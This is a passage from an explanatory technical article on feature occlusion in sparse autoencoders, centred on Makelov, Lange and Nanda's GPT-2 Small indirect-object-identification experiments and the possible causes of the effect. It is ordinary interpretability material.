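# Feature occlusion in sparse autoencoders

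## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and what counts as missing a concept?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into units a person can interpret. One unit might respond to the name "Mary", another to legal language. Since about 2023, SAEs have been a standard tool in mechanistic interpretability, the field in which researchers try to explain how a network computes its output.

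Feature occlusion is one way SAEs fail. In this failure, the language model uses two concepts at the same place, and the SAE learns good units for the one with the somewhat longer vector but few or none for the other. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) named the effect in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* after finding it in GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

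### Activations as sums of features

A language model turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into vectors, which it transforms layer by layer into a score for every possible next token. An activation is the vector, or list of numbers, that the model computes at one place for one token. For example, an attention head copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its query is an activation that determines which tokens it copies from. In GPT-2 Small, a query has 64 numbers.

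Individually, these numbers seldom have a clear meaning. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model stores a concept as a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any one coordinate. The idea goes back to word vectors. As *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) recounts, subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". In the strong form that matters for SAEs, every activation at a given place in the model is approximately a weighted sum of a few vectors from one large, fixed set, with no negative weights. A feature is a direction that the network itself uses in this way, and its magnitude is the length of the vector it adds to an activation when present.

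GPT-2 Small should complete the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Suppose that an activation on this prompt has only two coordinates, and that the feature for "the answer is Mary" contributes $u = (3, 0)$ and the feature for "the repeated name is John" contributes $v = (0, 2)$. The activation is their sum, $a = (3, 2)$. The two vectors have magnitudes 3 and 2, and because they are perpendicular, the squared length of the activation is the sum of their squared lengths, 13 = 9 + 4.

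Now add a feature for "the repeated name is Tom", with $w = (1.2, 1.6)$, also of length 2. Three features cannot all be perpendicular in two dimensions, and $w$ on its own puts 1.2 into the first coordinate. If we use that coordinate to detect Mary, a prompt without her gives 40% of the value that Mary's feature would. Researchers call it superposition when an activation holds more features than it has dimensions. The interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at a time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that without sparsity, the interference cancels whatever the model gains from storing the extra features.

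Both ideas are still hypotheses about language models in general, but they hold up fairly well for the narrow task of completing sentences like the one above. In the conference version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used labelled prompts to compute about 500 feature vectors for a 64-number query. When they replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with a mean plus three of these vectors, the model could still do the task.

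### Encoder, decoder and loss

Labels of that kind exist only for concepts that somebody has already thought of. An SAE has to find the features without them. It consists of $m$ latents, usually many more than the activation has dimensions, and each latent $j$ has an encoder direction $e_j$, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction $d_j$, which it writes. For an activation $a$ the SAE computes

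$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j \cdot (a - b_{dec}) + b_j\big), \qquad \hat a = b_{dec} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j\, d_j .$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a latent either fires with a positive value $f_j$ or stays off. The $b$ terms are learned offsets. The vector $\hat a$ is the reconstruction, and the difference $a - \hat a$ is the error term.

In the toy example, a latent for Mary could have the encoder direction $(4, -3)$ and the decoder direction $(1, 0)$. With all offsets at zero, the encoder gives 12 for $u$ alone, 0 for $w$, and −6 for $v$, which ReLU turns into 0. So this latent fires exactly when Mary is the answer, even though three features overlap in the plane. But its values are wrong. It drops to 6 when John is the repeated name, and neither 12 nor 6 is the right amount of $u$ to write. Rescaling the encoder can correct either value but not both. An SAE computes its latents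 in a single pass like this one and does not search for the best sparse combination for each activation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes SAEs' poor performance on data unlike their training data to this shortcut. It also warns that a concept can be linearly present in an activation even when no linear readout can recover it.

Training adjusts all these parameters to make the loss small over a large set of activations:

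$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad \lVert d_j \rVert = 1 .$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the sum of the latents' values, and its weight λ is called the L1 coefficient. A larger λ pushes more latents to zero, which lowers L0, the number of latents active on one input. It also influences which features get a latent. The decoder vectors are constrained to length 1 because otherwise, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, the SAE could double $d_j$ and halve $f_j$, which would halve that latent's penalty without changing the reconstruction. Under this constraint, the latent's value must account for the feature's length, so writing $u$ takes a value of 3 and writing $v$ takes a value of 2.

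A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latent values for each activation, which fixes L0 in advance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) points out that nothing in the loss then constrains how large those values are.

### Magnitude, frequency and effect

A feature's size, frequency and importance can each vary while the other two stay the same, so a large feature isn't necessarily common or important. The vector for a rare surname may be as long as the one for "John" but appear a thousandth as often. If the next step of the computation uses only the second coordinate of the toy activation, $v$ determines the output and $u$ has no effect, even though $u$ is longer.

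An SAE can miss features just because they are rare. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 known feature vectors. They drew the magnitudes of all features from one distribution but varied their probability of occurrence from about 3 in a million to about 6 in a hundred. Three of the four SAE types recovered 7–9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Before attributing a missing latent to occlusion, researchers therefore have to rule out that the concept was simply rare.

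Effect on the output is the hardest of these properties to establish because it requires intervening on the model, not just observing activations. In an ablation, the experimenter runs the model, overwrites all or part of an activation, and records how the output changes. The simplest choice is to overwrite it with zeros, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note in *The Hydra Effect* that this typically puts the network into a state unlike any it was in during training. Mean ablation instead uses the average activation over a set of prompts. If all the prompts are of the Mary-and-John type, the average preserves what they share, such as grammar, and removes what distinguishes them.

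Activation patching is more selective. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the usual procedure. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, run the model on the first and save its activations, then run it on the second while overwriting a chosen activation with the saved one. In the toy case, the first prompt could have Tom where the second has John. The patch turns $u + v = (3, 2)$ into $u + w = (4.2, 1.6)$ and changes nothing else in the second run except the later computation that depends on it. For prompts of this type, the usual measure is the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. If the patch changes the logit difference, the identity of the repeated name matters at that place.

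A concept is causally relevant if removing or replacing it in an activation changes the output, but neither test is conclusive. Disabling an important head can make it look minor, because some models have backup heads that take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. Replacing activations, known as patching, can also make a component look more important than it is, by switching on a pathway that is dormant in normal use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews this second problem and the disagreement over how common it is.

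### When a latent matches a concept

A decoder vector that points in the same direction as a feature is not enough to show that an SAE has learned a concept, even when the concept is present and causally relevant. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) intervened on latents whose decoder vectors closely matched a feature (cosine similarity of at least 0.90). In a well-trained SAE, 9% of the matches were inert, and in a degraded one, up to 77% were. These matches were inert because the latent never fired when the feature was present.

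The alternative is to look at when the latent fires. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of data points, and learning as the alignment of two sets. Let $A$ be the prompts where the concept holds and $F$ the prompts where the latent fires. Precision is the share of $F$ that lies in $A$, recall is the share of $A$ that lies in $F$, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean:

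$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts have John as the repeated name, and a latent fires on 60 prompts, 40 of which are John prompts. Its precision is 40/60, or 0.67, its recall is 40/50, or 0.80, and its F1 is 0.73. A latent that fires on all 1,000 prompts has perfect recall but a precision of 0.05, so its F1 is about 0.10.

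The F1 score a latent needs to count as capturing a concept is a matter of convention. Makelov and colleagues show that an F1 of $\alpha$ guarantees that precision and recall are each at least $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$. This minimum is 0.67 at their usual threshold of 0.8, but only 0.33 at the threshold of 0.5 they use to count latents for names. A threshold of 0.5 would be useless for a concept that holds for half the prompts, since a latent that is always on scores 0.67.

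The score also doesn't account for how strongly a latent fires, so a latent that fires weakly on everything and strongly on John prompts scores poorly. And it measures only one latent at a time. If three latents each fire on a different third of the John prompts and nowhere else, each has an F1 of 0.5, though together they identify John perfectly. So if every latent scores low, the SAE has no clean latent for the concept, but the information may still be in the SAE.

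### What feature occlusion is

Feature occlusion is an SAE's failure to learn clean latents for a causally relevant concept when the same activation contains a larger-magnitude concept. The 2024 version of the original paper describes smaller concepts as "robustly overshadowed by even slightly higher-magnitude ones". In the GPT-2 case, the concepts were the two names in the sentence, and ablating either one changed the logit difference by about 0.5, so both were causally relevant.

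The definition requires the model to represent the concept at that place and use it, because otherwise the SAE has missed nothing that matters for the output. It also requires the larger concept to have clean latents of its own, because otherwise the SAE is just bad overall. The mention of magnitude calls for caution because it already assumes an explanation. We can observe that a concept lacks clean latents while a larger one has them, but showing that the difference in magnitude caused this requires separate experiments.

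A good reconstruction can still miss a concept, because the squared error measures the length of what the reconstruction leaves out and contains no term for the model's output. In the toy example, a reconstruction that keeps $u$ and drops $v$ has an error of 4, and one that keeps $v$ and drops $u$ has an error of 9. The first has the lower error even if the output depends on $v$ alone. Makelov and colleagues call the training objective "only a substitute for the true goal of finding meaningful features".

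Reconstruction quality is usually summarized by explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the activations. It can be very high even when an SAE misses a lot. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model in which about 99.9% of the variance at the layer they studied lies along a single direction because of a few enormous values. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, since a third of the remaining 0.1% is only about 0.03% of the total. This is an extreme case, and the dominant direction is not a rival concept, as it would be in occlusion. But explained variance also weights features by squared length when one is only a little longer than another. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, where no single direction dominated, SAEs that had recovered 7–9%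 of the features still explained 71% of the variance.

An SAE can have almost no reconstruction error and still miss a concept. Makelov and colleagues imagine an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of the two names and their order, about 93,000 in total for their 216 names. One active latent would reconstruct any prompt nearly perfectly. But the prompts where John is the repeated name would be split evenly among 430 latents, so the best F1 score of any single latent for "the repeated name is John" would be about 0.005.

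## How was occlusion found, and is magnitude shown to be the cause?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda found occlusion while developing a way to evaluate SAEs. Since nobody knows a language model's true features, researchers mostly judge SAEs by indirect measures, such as the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Makelov and colleagues instead chose a narrow task whose workings other researchers had already traced, and checked whether SAEs had latents matching the feature vectors they had computed from labelled prompts. At one attention head, the SAEs had latents for most names in one role and for very few in the other.

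### Two names in one query

The task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John is called indirect object identification (IOI). Each prompt has three attributes. IO is the name that appears once (Mary), S is the name that appears twice (John), and Pos is the order of the two names in the opening clause. If the prompt began "When John and Mary went", only Pos would change.

Makelov and colleagues generated their prompts from three sentence templates and 216 names. On test prompts, GPT-2 Small's top prediction was the right name about 91% of the time. The logit difference averaged about 3.3 and was positive in about 99% of cases. The two percentages differ because a third word sometimes scores higher than both names.

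Kevin Wang and colleagues had worked out in 2022 how GPT-2 Small does this. Some attention heads detect that John appears twice. Others, the S-inhibition heads, carry John's identity and position to the last token, "to", where the model predicts the next word. There, name mover heads attend to the earlier names and copy one. The signal from the S-inhibition heads makes the name mover heads attend less to John, so they copy Mary.

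Occlusion appeared in the query of the name mover L10H0 (head 0 in layer 10). Many places in this circuit carry both S and Pos, but Makelov and colleagues single out this query as the place that also carries IO. They traced IO to L9H6 and L9H9, two name movers in layer 9 that have already added the answer to the running sum that later layers read. S and Pos come from the S-inhibition heads.

How much L10H0 attends to an earlier token depends on the dot product of the query $q$ with that token's key $k$, another vector of 64 numbers. If both vectors are sums of features, the attention score is a sum over pairs of features:

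$$\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt{64}} \approx \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} q_i\cdot k_j .$$

The $q_i$ are the average query and the query's IO, S and Pos vectors, and the $k_j$ are the same for the key. Most pairs contribute almost nothing, except S with S at John's first position, IO with IO at Mary's position, and Pos with Pos at both. The IO pair is negative, so having Mary in the query reduces the head's attention to Mary. The S pair does the same for John. The head therefore relies on Pos to choose between the two names.

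Ablating either name changes the logit difference by about 0.5, which is 15% of its usual value. Makelov and colleagues give the size of the two changes but not their direction. The pair analysis suggests that they go in opposite directions, since the head should copy John more often without S and Mary more often without IO. The effects are about equally large either way, so importance to the output doesn't explain why an SAE would learn one name and miss the other.

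### Computing the vectors from labels

Makelov and colleagues call the set of vectors they computed from labels a supervised dictionary. They assume that the query for a prompt $p$ is approximately

$$q(p) \approx \bar q + u_{\mathrm{IO}(p)} + u_{\mathrm{S}(p)} + u_{\mathrm{Pos}(p)},$$

where $\bar q$ is the average query over all prompts. They get each vector by taking a conditional mean and subtracting the overall mean. For Mary as the answer, this gives

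$$u_{\mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,q \mid \mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{Mary}\,] - \bar q .$$

This works because the attributes vary almost independently. In prompts where Mary is the answer, the repeated name can be any of the other 215 names, so their vectors nearly cancel in the average. Only 1/215 of one S vector is left, because Mary can't also be the repeated name. The two Pos vectors also nearly cancel.

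The dictionary for this query has 434 vectors (216 names in each role, plus two orders), which the paper rounds to about 500. Unlike an SAE, this dictionary always adds a vector at the same strength, which is reasonable here because a name either is the answer or isn't.

A conditional mean can be computed for any label, even one the model doesn't represent. But Makelov and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the vectors for an attribute shrink to zero if no linear classifier can predict that attribute from the activation better than always guessing the most common value. They used 20,000 prompts, about 93 per name, so some random variation remains, but it is small. The S vectors in the L10H0 query are far from zero, so the identity of the repeated name is linearly present there, and an SAE that lacks latents for it has missed information in the activation.

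The choice of attributes also matters. A dictionary with one attribute for each of the three name slots approximated the model's behaviour badly. Giving each name separate vectors for the two name orders produced nearly the same reconstructions as the original three attributes. So IO, S and Pos are one possible description among others, though not an arbitrary one.

### The training grid

The gap between the names first showed up in SAEs trained on IOI prompts with ordinary settings. To test whether poor settings caused it, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the L10H0 query with a much wider range of settings. They used 100,000 prompts, more than the roughly 93,000 possible combinations of IO, S and Pos, and trained for up to 6,000 passes over the data. They varied λ by a factor of 100 and used up to 8,192 latents.

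The table below gives the share of the 216 names for which some latent reached an F1 of at least 0.5. In each cell, the first number is for IO and the second for S.

| λ | 1,024 latents | 2,048 latents | 4,096 latents | 8,192 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.81 / 0.05 | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.84 / 0.09 | 0.85 / 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 / 0.01 | 0.57 / 0.01 | 0.63 / 0.06 | 0.63 / 0.06 |
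| 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.13 / 0.00 | 0.44 / 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.00 |

At λ = 4.0, the SAEs have no latents for names in either role. At every other value of λ, they have latents for far more IO names than S names. The best SAE has latents for about 184 of the IO names, while no SAE has latents for more than 22 of the S names.

A shortage of latents can't explain this. The largest SAEs have about 19 latents for every vector in the supervised dictionary. S's share at λ = 1.0 rises only from 5% to 10% as the SAE grows eightfold. At that rate, no SAE of a practical size would bring S's share up to IO's.

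Rarity, which was the problem in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, can't explain it either. The names for both roles come from the same list, so if the draws are uniform, John is the answer in about 460 of the 100,000 prompts and the repeated name in about 460 others.

However, the grid is coarse in λ. Neighbouring values differ by a factor of four or five, and the IO share falls from over 80% at 1.0 to zero at 4.0. S might do better at some value in between, though it would have to do far better to close the gap. A finer sweep would take little compute and would show whether it does.

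We should also be careful about what a low share for S means. Suppose a latent fires on every prompt where the repeated name is one of $k$ names, and on no others. For each of these names its recall is 1 and its precision is $1/k$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2}{k+1}.$$

A latent shared by three names just passes the F1 threshold of 0.5, and one shared by four names scores 0.4 and fails. A latent that fires for John only when he comes first in the sentence also passes, with a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The S names that fail might therefore be in the SAE, in latents that each cover a larger group of names.

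This is plausible, because Makelov and colleagues say that the SAEs they trained across the circuit resemble a code of small, overlapping groups of names more than any other scheme they considered. So the grid shows occlusion, but it doesn't show that the SAEs have lost the information about S.

SAEs have no general difficulty with repeated names. For the first-layer heads that detect duplicates, Makelov and colleagues report almost only latents for S. Those heads run before the model has identified the answer. This fits the idea that the presence of IO causes the difficulty in L10H0, though heads ten layers apart differ in many other ways.

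### Comparing the magnitudes

Makelov and colleagues used the supervised dictionary to compare the lengths of the two sets of vectors. Both distributions lie roughly between 1.5 and 3.5, and the IO vectors are longer, "significantly (but not by much)". This modest difference in length accompanies a more than eightfold difference in the share of names that get a latent. That made magnitude a candidate cause, though the effect is surprising given how little the lengths differ.

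The comparison is weak evidence that magnitude causes occlusion, because the two groups of vectors differ in more than length. IO reaches the query from other name movers, and S from S-inhibition heads. The groups may also differ in how similar the vectors within each group are, or in how much each name's contribution varies from prompt to prompt. Any of these differences could affect what an SAE learns.

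Comparing names within each group would be more informative. The S vectors vary in length too, and up to 22 S names did get a latent. If magnitude is the cause, those names should tend to have the longest S vectors, and the IO names without a latent should tend to have the shortest IO vectors. Plotting each name's best F1 score against the length of its vector would test this without new training. Makelov and colleagues report the lengths and the shares but not the relation between them.

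### Shrinking the larger feature

They did test magnitude by changing it. For each prompt, Makelov and colleagues subtracted a fraction α of the IO vector from the query:

$$q_\alpha(p) = q(p) - \alpha\, u_{\mathrm{IO}(p)}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

They then trained SAEs on the altered queries. In the previous section's two-dimensional example, where Mary contributes (3, 0) and John (0, 2), an α of 0.5 turns the activation (3, 2) into (1.5, 2). John's vector is unchanged but is now the longer of the two.

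As α increased from 0 to 1, the share of IO names with a latent fell and the share of S names with one rose. Makelov and colleagues used SAEs with 1,024 latents and a λ of 0.2, which they had not tuned for this experiment.

The fall in IO is little evidence about what causes occlusion, because the design guarantees it. At α = 1, the average query is the same for every IO name, so a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, by the result behind the supervised dictionary. IO latents would therefore disappear whatever causes occlusion. The rise in S is more informative because the model, the prompts and the S vectors all stayed the same. The IO vectors must therefore have been part of what kept the SAE from learning S.

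But the IO vectors could have done this without being longer. Subtracting them changes at least three other things.

The most important alternative explanation is interference. With 434 vectors in 64 dimensions, a latent for John as the repeated name also picks up some of whichever IO vector is present. Shrinking the IO vectors reduces this noise, which alone could improve the S latents even if training did not favor larger features.

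Shrinking IO also leaves the SAE with fewer features to represent. An unaltered query contains three, but at α = 1 it effectively contains two. The SAE no longer needs latents for 216 IO names, and it no longer incurs the L1 penalty for having one of them active on every prompt. S's gains might therefore come from removing a competing feature, whatever that feature's magnitude.

Rescaling is another possible confound. Makelov and colleagues normally scale activations to a fixed average length before training an SAE, and they don't say whether they did this again after each subtraction. If they did, removing IO made the rescaled S vectors longer while λ stayed the same, so the SAE in effect trained on S with a weaker penalty.

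The experiment also used settings at which the SAE already did badly on the larger feature, IO. In the grid, an SAE with 1,024 latents and a λ of 0.2 has latents for 38% of IO names and 1% of S names, compared with 81% and 5% at the same size and a λ of 1.0. The share of S names with latents never reached one half, even when IO was gone. Since IO itself only reaches 38% at these settings, this may be the limit of what such an SAE can do. The experiment doesn't show whether removing IO at a better λ would raise the share for S to 80%, or whether most S names would still lack a latent for some other reason.

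The curves could still provide a sharper test of the role of magnitude. If only the relative length of the vectors matters, S should overtake IO at the point where the two have the same length, which is at

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\lVert u_{\mathrm{S}}\rVert}{\lVert u_{\mathrm{IO}}\rVert}.$$

For lengths of 3 and 2, this is α = 1/3, and it is closer to zero when the lengths differ less. If S overtook IO only at a much larger α, equal magnitude would not be enough to remove IO's advantage. Makelov and colleagues describe the two trends but don't compare the crossing point with the lengths.

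### Random vectors with two lengths

To see whether a difference in magnitude is enough by itself, Makelov and colleagues built artificial data with nearly everything else removed. Each artificial activation is a sum

$$a = u_i + v_j ,$$

with $i$ and $j$ drawn at random from 1 to 216. The $u_i$ and $v_j$ are random vectors in 64 dimensions. The experimenters rescaled the $u_i$ so that their mean length matched that of the real IO vectors, and the $v_j$ so that theirs matched the real S vectors. There is no language model, no grammar and no Pos. The two groups have the same number of vectors, which occur equally often and point in random directions, so only their length differs systematically.

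They trained SAEs with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 latents, six values of λ from 0.0125 to 2.0, two batch sizes and three learning rates, for 1,000 passes over the data. A vector counted as found if some latent reached an F1 of 0.9. The SAEs easily found the longer vectors, with one latent for each, but had more difficulty with the shorter ones.

So a difference in magnitude can cause an SAE to learn one group of features better than another. This is the cleanest evidence for the magnitude hypothesis, because the confounds of the subtraction experiment don't apply. IO and S stay in the data together and differ only in length.

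Makelov and colleagues note, however, that the effect weakens at lower F1 thresholds and eventually disappears. In GPT-2 Small, the deficit is already large at a threshold of 0.5. The shorter artificial vectors may therefore have latents that are only somewhat imprecise, whereas most S names have no latent that matches them even roughly.

A rough calculation shows how interference could produce this milder effect. Take vectors of length 3 and 2 with random directions in 64 dimensions. The dot product of a unit vector with a random vector of length $L$ is typically about $L/8$. Suppose a latent detects one of the shorter vectors by taking the input's dot product with that vector's direction. When the vector is present, the result is 2, give or take about 0.38 from the longer vector present with it. When the vector is absent, the result is 0, give or take about 0.45 from the two vectors present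 instead.

Activations without John outnumber those with him by 215 to 1, so a false alarm rate of only 4 in 10,000 lowers precision to about 0.91, even though this separation seems comfortable. If the latent fires above a threshold of 1.5, which is about the best choice, its recall and F1 are also about 0.91. The same calculation for a vector of length 3 gives an F1 above 0.99.

In this example, a latent for a shorter vector can only just pass a threshold of 0.9, and with some variation in length and direction many would fail. All would pass at 0.5. The artificial data shows the same pattern, which can arise even if training doesn't favour the longer vectors. But the result depends on the lengths. With lengths of 2.7 and 2.3, the shorter vector reaches about 0.98, so random interference would explain little of the gap even at a threshold of 0.9. A direction chosen to avoid the worst overlaps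 would score slightly higher.

The same calculation counts against interference, at least in this simple form, as the explanation for GPT-2 Small. Random overlap between vectors of these lengths lowers F1 far too little to bring it below 0.5. If interference is responsible for the missing S latents, the real vectors must overlap much more than random ones.

### What the real vectors might add

Since magnitude with random directions doesn't reproduce the deficit at F1 = 0.5, something in the real query must make it worse. An obvious candidate is Pos, which the artificial data leaves out. Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on this query split Pos, which has only two values, into ten or more latents without a clear meaning. Perhaps Pos and IO both contribute to the deficit in S.

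Similarity among the S vectors may also be a cause. A vector's length doesn't determine how far it is from the others in its group. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the vectors for John and Tom as the repeated name were (0, 2) and (1.2, 1.6). Both have length 2, but they are only 1.26 apart, while perpendicular vectors of that length would be 2.83 apart. An SAE could use one latent for both names and write a vector halfway between them, with a squared error of only 0.4 per prompt. If the S vectors are more alike than the IO vectors, the SAE benefits more from grouping S names, and the groups will fail the F1 test.

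On this account magnitude would still matter, but only the length of the part of the vector that distinguishes one name from the others. IO and S could differ much more in that length than in the length of their full vectors. Makelov and colleagues discuss a related idea, in which the model stores a long vector for a name's typical gender and adds a short correction for the individual name. They tried this decomposition in their supervised dictionary and found no additional benefit. That makes gender a less likely basis for grouping, but names could also resemble each other in other ways, such as their frequency in text or first letter.

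A linear probe, which is a classifier trained on labelled activations, could show how much of the problem lies in the vectors. Makelov and colleagues trained probes for IO, S and Pos throughout the circuit and found high accuracy overall, but they report averages over groups of heads, with no separate figure for S in L10H0. High accuracy is also easier to achieve with a probe, because its prediction is the highest-scoring of all 216 names, while whether a latent fires depends on its own score alone. The right benchmark would be the F1 score of a single linear threshold trained to detect one S name in this query. A high score for most names would mean that a clean latent is possible and the SAE has failed to learn it, while a low score would mean that no SAE with this kind of encoder could have done much better.

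### How the claim changed between versions

Makelov and colleagues hypothesize that magnitude is "a driver of occlusion" rather than the only cause. The prominence they give the finding has changed. In the arXiv version of May 2024, they name feature occlusion in the abstract and describe it in the main text. In their list of contributions, they write that SAEs tend to learn "only the higher-magnitude" of two attributes. This goes further than the data, because the SAEs in the grid also learn some of the S names.

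The abstract of the 2025 conference version (ICLR) refers more generally to the role of feature magnitudes in the solutions that SAEs prefer, without using the term "occlusion". The main text mentions the tendency in one sentence, and Makelov and colleagues say they moved the experiments to an appendix for lack of space. They did not withdraw the claim or report new evidence against it. The conference version also tests two newer types of SAE, Gated and TopK, on editing the model's activations, but the occlusion grid still covers only SAEs with an L1 coefficient.

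### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The natural next step is to change magnitude in the other direction. Instead of shrinking IO, an experimenter could lengthen S and leave IO alone:

$$q_\beta(p) = q(p) + \beta\, u_{\mathrm{S}(p)}, \qquad \beta \ge 0 .$$

Both names stay in the query, so the SAE has as much to represent as before. A rise in S latents would not show that magnitude is the cause, because a longer S vector is also easier to distinguish from the noise that IO adds. The change in IO latents would be more informative. If training favours whichever feature is larger, IO should lose most of its latents once S is clearly longer, and the two rows of the grid should roughly swap values. If the cause is only interference, IO should get a little worse as S adds more noise, but its latents should not vanish. If S still has no latents even when it is longer than IO, the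 cause lies in the S vectors themselves, for example in their similarity to each other. The experimenter would have to keep λ and the scaling of the activations fixed, so that the length of the S vectors in the SAE's units changes only through the intended lengthening.

Interference could also be removed without changing any lengths. An experimenter could subtract the IO vector from the 64 numbers of the query and write it into 64 new coordinates, so that the SAE trains on activations with 128 numbers:

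$$q'(p) = \big(q(p) - u_{\mathrm{IO}(p)},\; u_{\mathrm{IO}(p)}\big).$$

The IO vectors are as long as before and the SAE still has to represent them, but they are now perpendicular to every S vector. If S latents appear, overlap with IO was preventing them. If they don't, overlap was not the cause, and magnitude remains a possible cause, along with the other differences between the two groups.

GPT-2 Small also contains a control that doesn't require altering activations. The name movers in layer 9, L9H6 and L9H9, do the same job as L10H0, and their queries carry S and Pos. But Makelov and colleagues found no sign that IO influences their attention in the same way. If IO hides S in L10H0, SAEs trained on those two heads' queries over the same grid should have many more latents for S than L10H0's.

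They might not. In a survey of latents across the circuit, Makelov and colleagues remark that the name movers' queries seem to contain only Pos latents. If that holds for the two heads in layer 9, S is missing there without any competition from IO, and the explanation for L10H0 would have to change. Pos might be hiding S, or S might be hard to learn in any name mover's query. This evidence is weak, because the remark also leaves out the IO latents that the grid found in L10H0, so the survey must have been less sensitive than the grid.

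## Why would training favour the larger of two features?

A feature's magnitude affects both terms of the training loss, the squared error and the penalty on latent values. Giving a larger feature a latent reduces the loss more, and we can calculate exactly how much more for a single feature. Whether this difference is enough to leave almost all the repeated names in L10H0 without a latent is a separate question.

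### The value of a latent

Suppose an activation contains one feature of magnitude $m$ and nothing else, and a latent's decoder vector points exactly along it. If the latent fires with value $f$, the loss is

$$(m - f)^2 + \lambda f .$$

Raising $f$ towards $m$ reduces the error, but each unit of $f$ costs λ. The two effects balance at $f = m - \lambda/2$, where the loss is $\lambda m - \lambda^2/4$. Without the latent, the loss would be $m^2$. So each time the latent fires, it saves

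$$m^2 - \left(\lambda m - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = \left(m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 .$$

This holds if $m$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. Otherwise, the best value is zero and the latent doesn't reduce the loss. For a feature above this threshold that is present with probability $p$, the latent reduces the average training loss by $p\,(m - \lambda/2)^2$.

The two features could, for example, have magnitudes of 2.6 and 2.3. These values are invented, but both lie within the range of magnitudes of the real name vectors in L10H0.

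| λ | Best value, 2.6 / 2.3 | Saving, 2.6 / 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 / 2.2 | 6.25 / 4.84 |
| 1 | 2.1 / 1.8 | 4.41 / 3.24 |
| 4 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 0.36 / 0.09 |
| 4.8 | 0.2 / 0 | 0.04 / 0 |

At λ = 1, a latent for the larger feature reduces the training loss 1.36 times as much as one for the smaller. At λ = 4 it reduces the loss four times as much, and at λ = 4.8 only a latent for the larger feature reduces it at all, because the smaller feature's length of 2.3 is below the threshold of 2.4. A smaller feature can make up for its length by occurring more often. At λ = 1, the two latents would reduce the loss equally if the smaller feature occurred 1.36 times as often as the larger.

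The best value is always λ/2 less than the true magnitude, an effect known as shrinkage. At λ = 1, the SAE leaves a length of 0.5 from each feature in the error term. Since both features lose the same amount, the smaller one loses a larger share, 22% against 19%. At λ = 4, the shares are 87% and 77%, and the latents would make the first feature look twice as long as the second, when it is only 13% longer.

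The threshold doesn't seem to explain occlusion, because it separates the two features only when λ is in a narrow range, between 4.6 and 5.2. Rescaling the activations changes both lengths by the same factor, so it moves this range but keeps the ratio of its endpoints the same. In the L10H0 grid, S did far worse than IO at λ = 1.0, 0.2 and 0.04, which span a factor of 25. Even if the range lay around 1.0, most S names would be well above the threshold at λ = 0.2, where the largest SAE still had latents for only 6% of them.

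### Separate latents or one per pair

An IOI query always contains two names. Suppose Mary contributes a vector of length 2.6 and John a perpendicular one of length 2.3, ignoring Pos and with λ = 1. A feature of length $m$ with its own latent adds $\lambda m - \lambda^2/4$ to the loss, which is 2.35 for Mary and 2.05 for John. Without a latent, John adds 2.3², or 5.29. The combined activation has length $\sqrt{2.6^2 + 2.3^2} = 3.47$, so a single latent for the combination of Mary and John adds 3.22.

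| Latents in the SAE | Loss per prompt | Latents needed for 216 names |
|---|---|---|
| For the larger feature only | 7.64 | 216 |
| Separate latents for both | 4.40 | 432 |
| One latent per pair | 3.22 | 46,440 |

Pair latents have the lowest loss because the penalty applies to the sum of the latent values. With two separate latents, that sum is the total length of the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, while the pair latent's value is only the length of the hypotenuse. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) makes this argument in general. If two latents with different directions fire on an activation, one latent aligned with their combined output can reconstruct the activation equally well with a lower penalty. With enough latents, an optimal SAE can therefore have one for every distinct activation in its training data.

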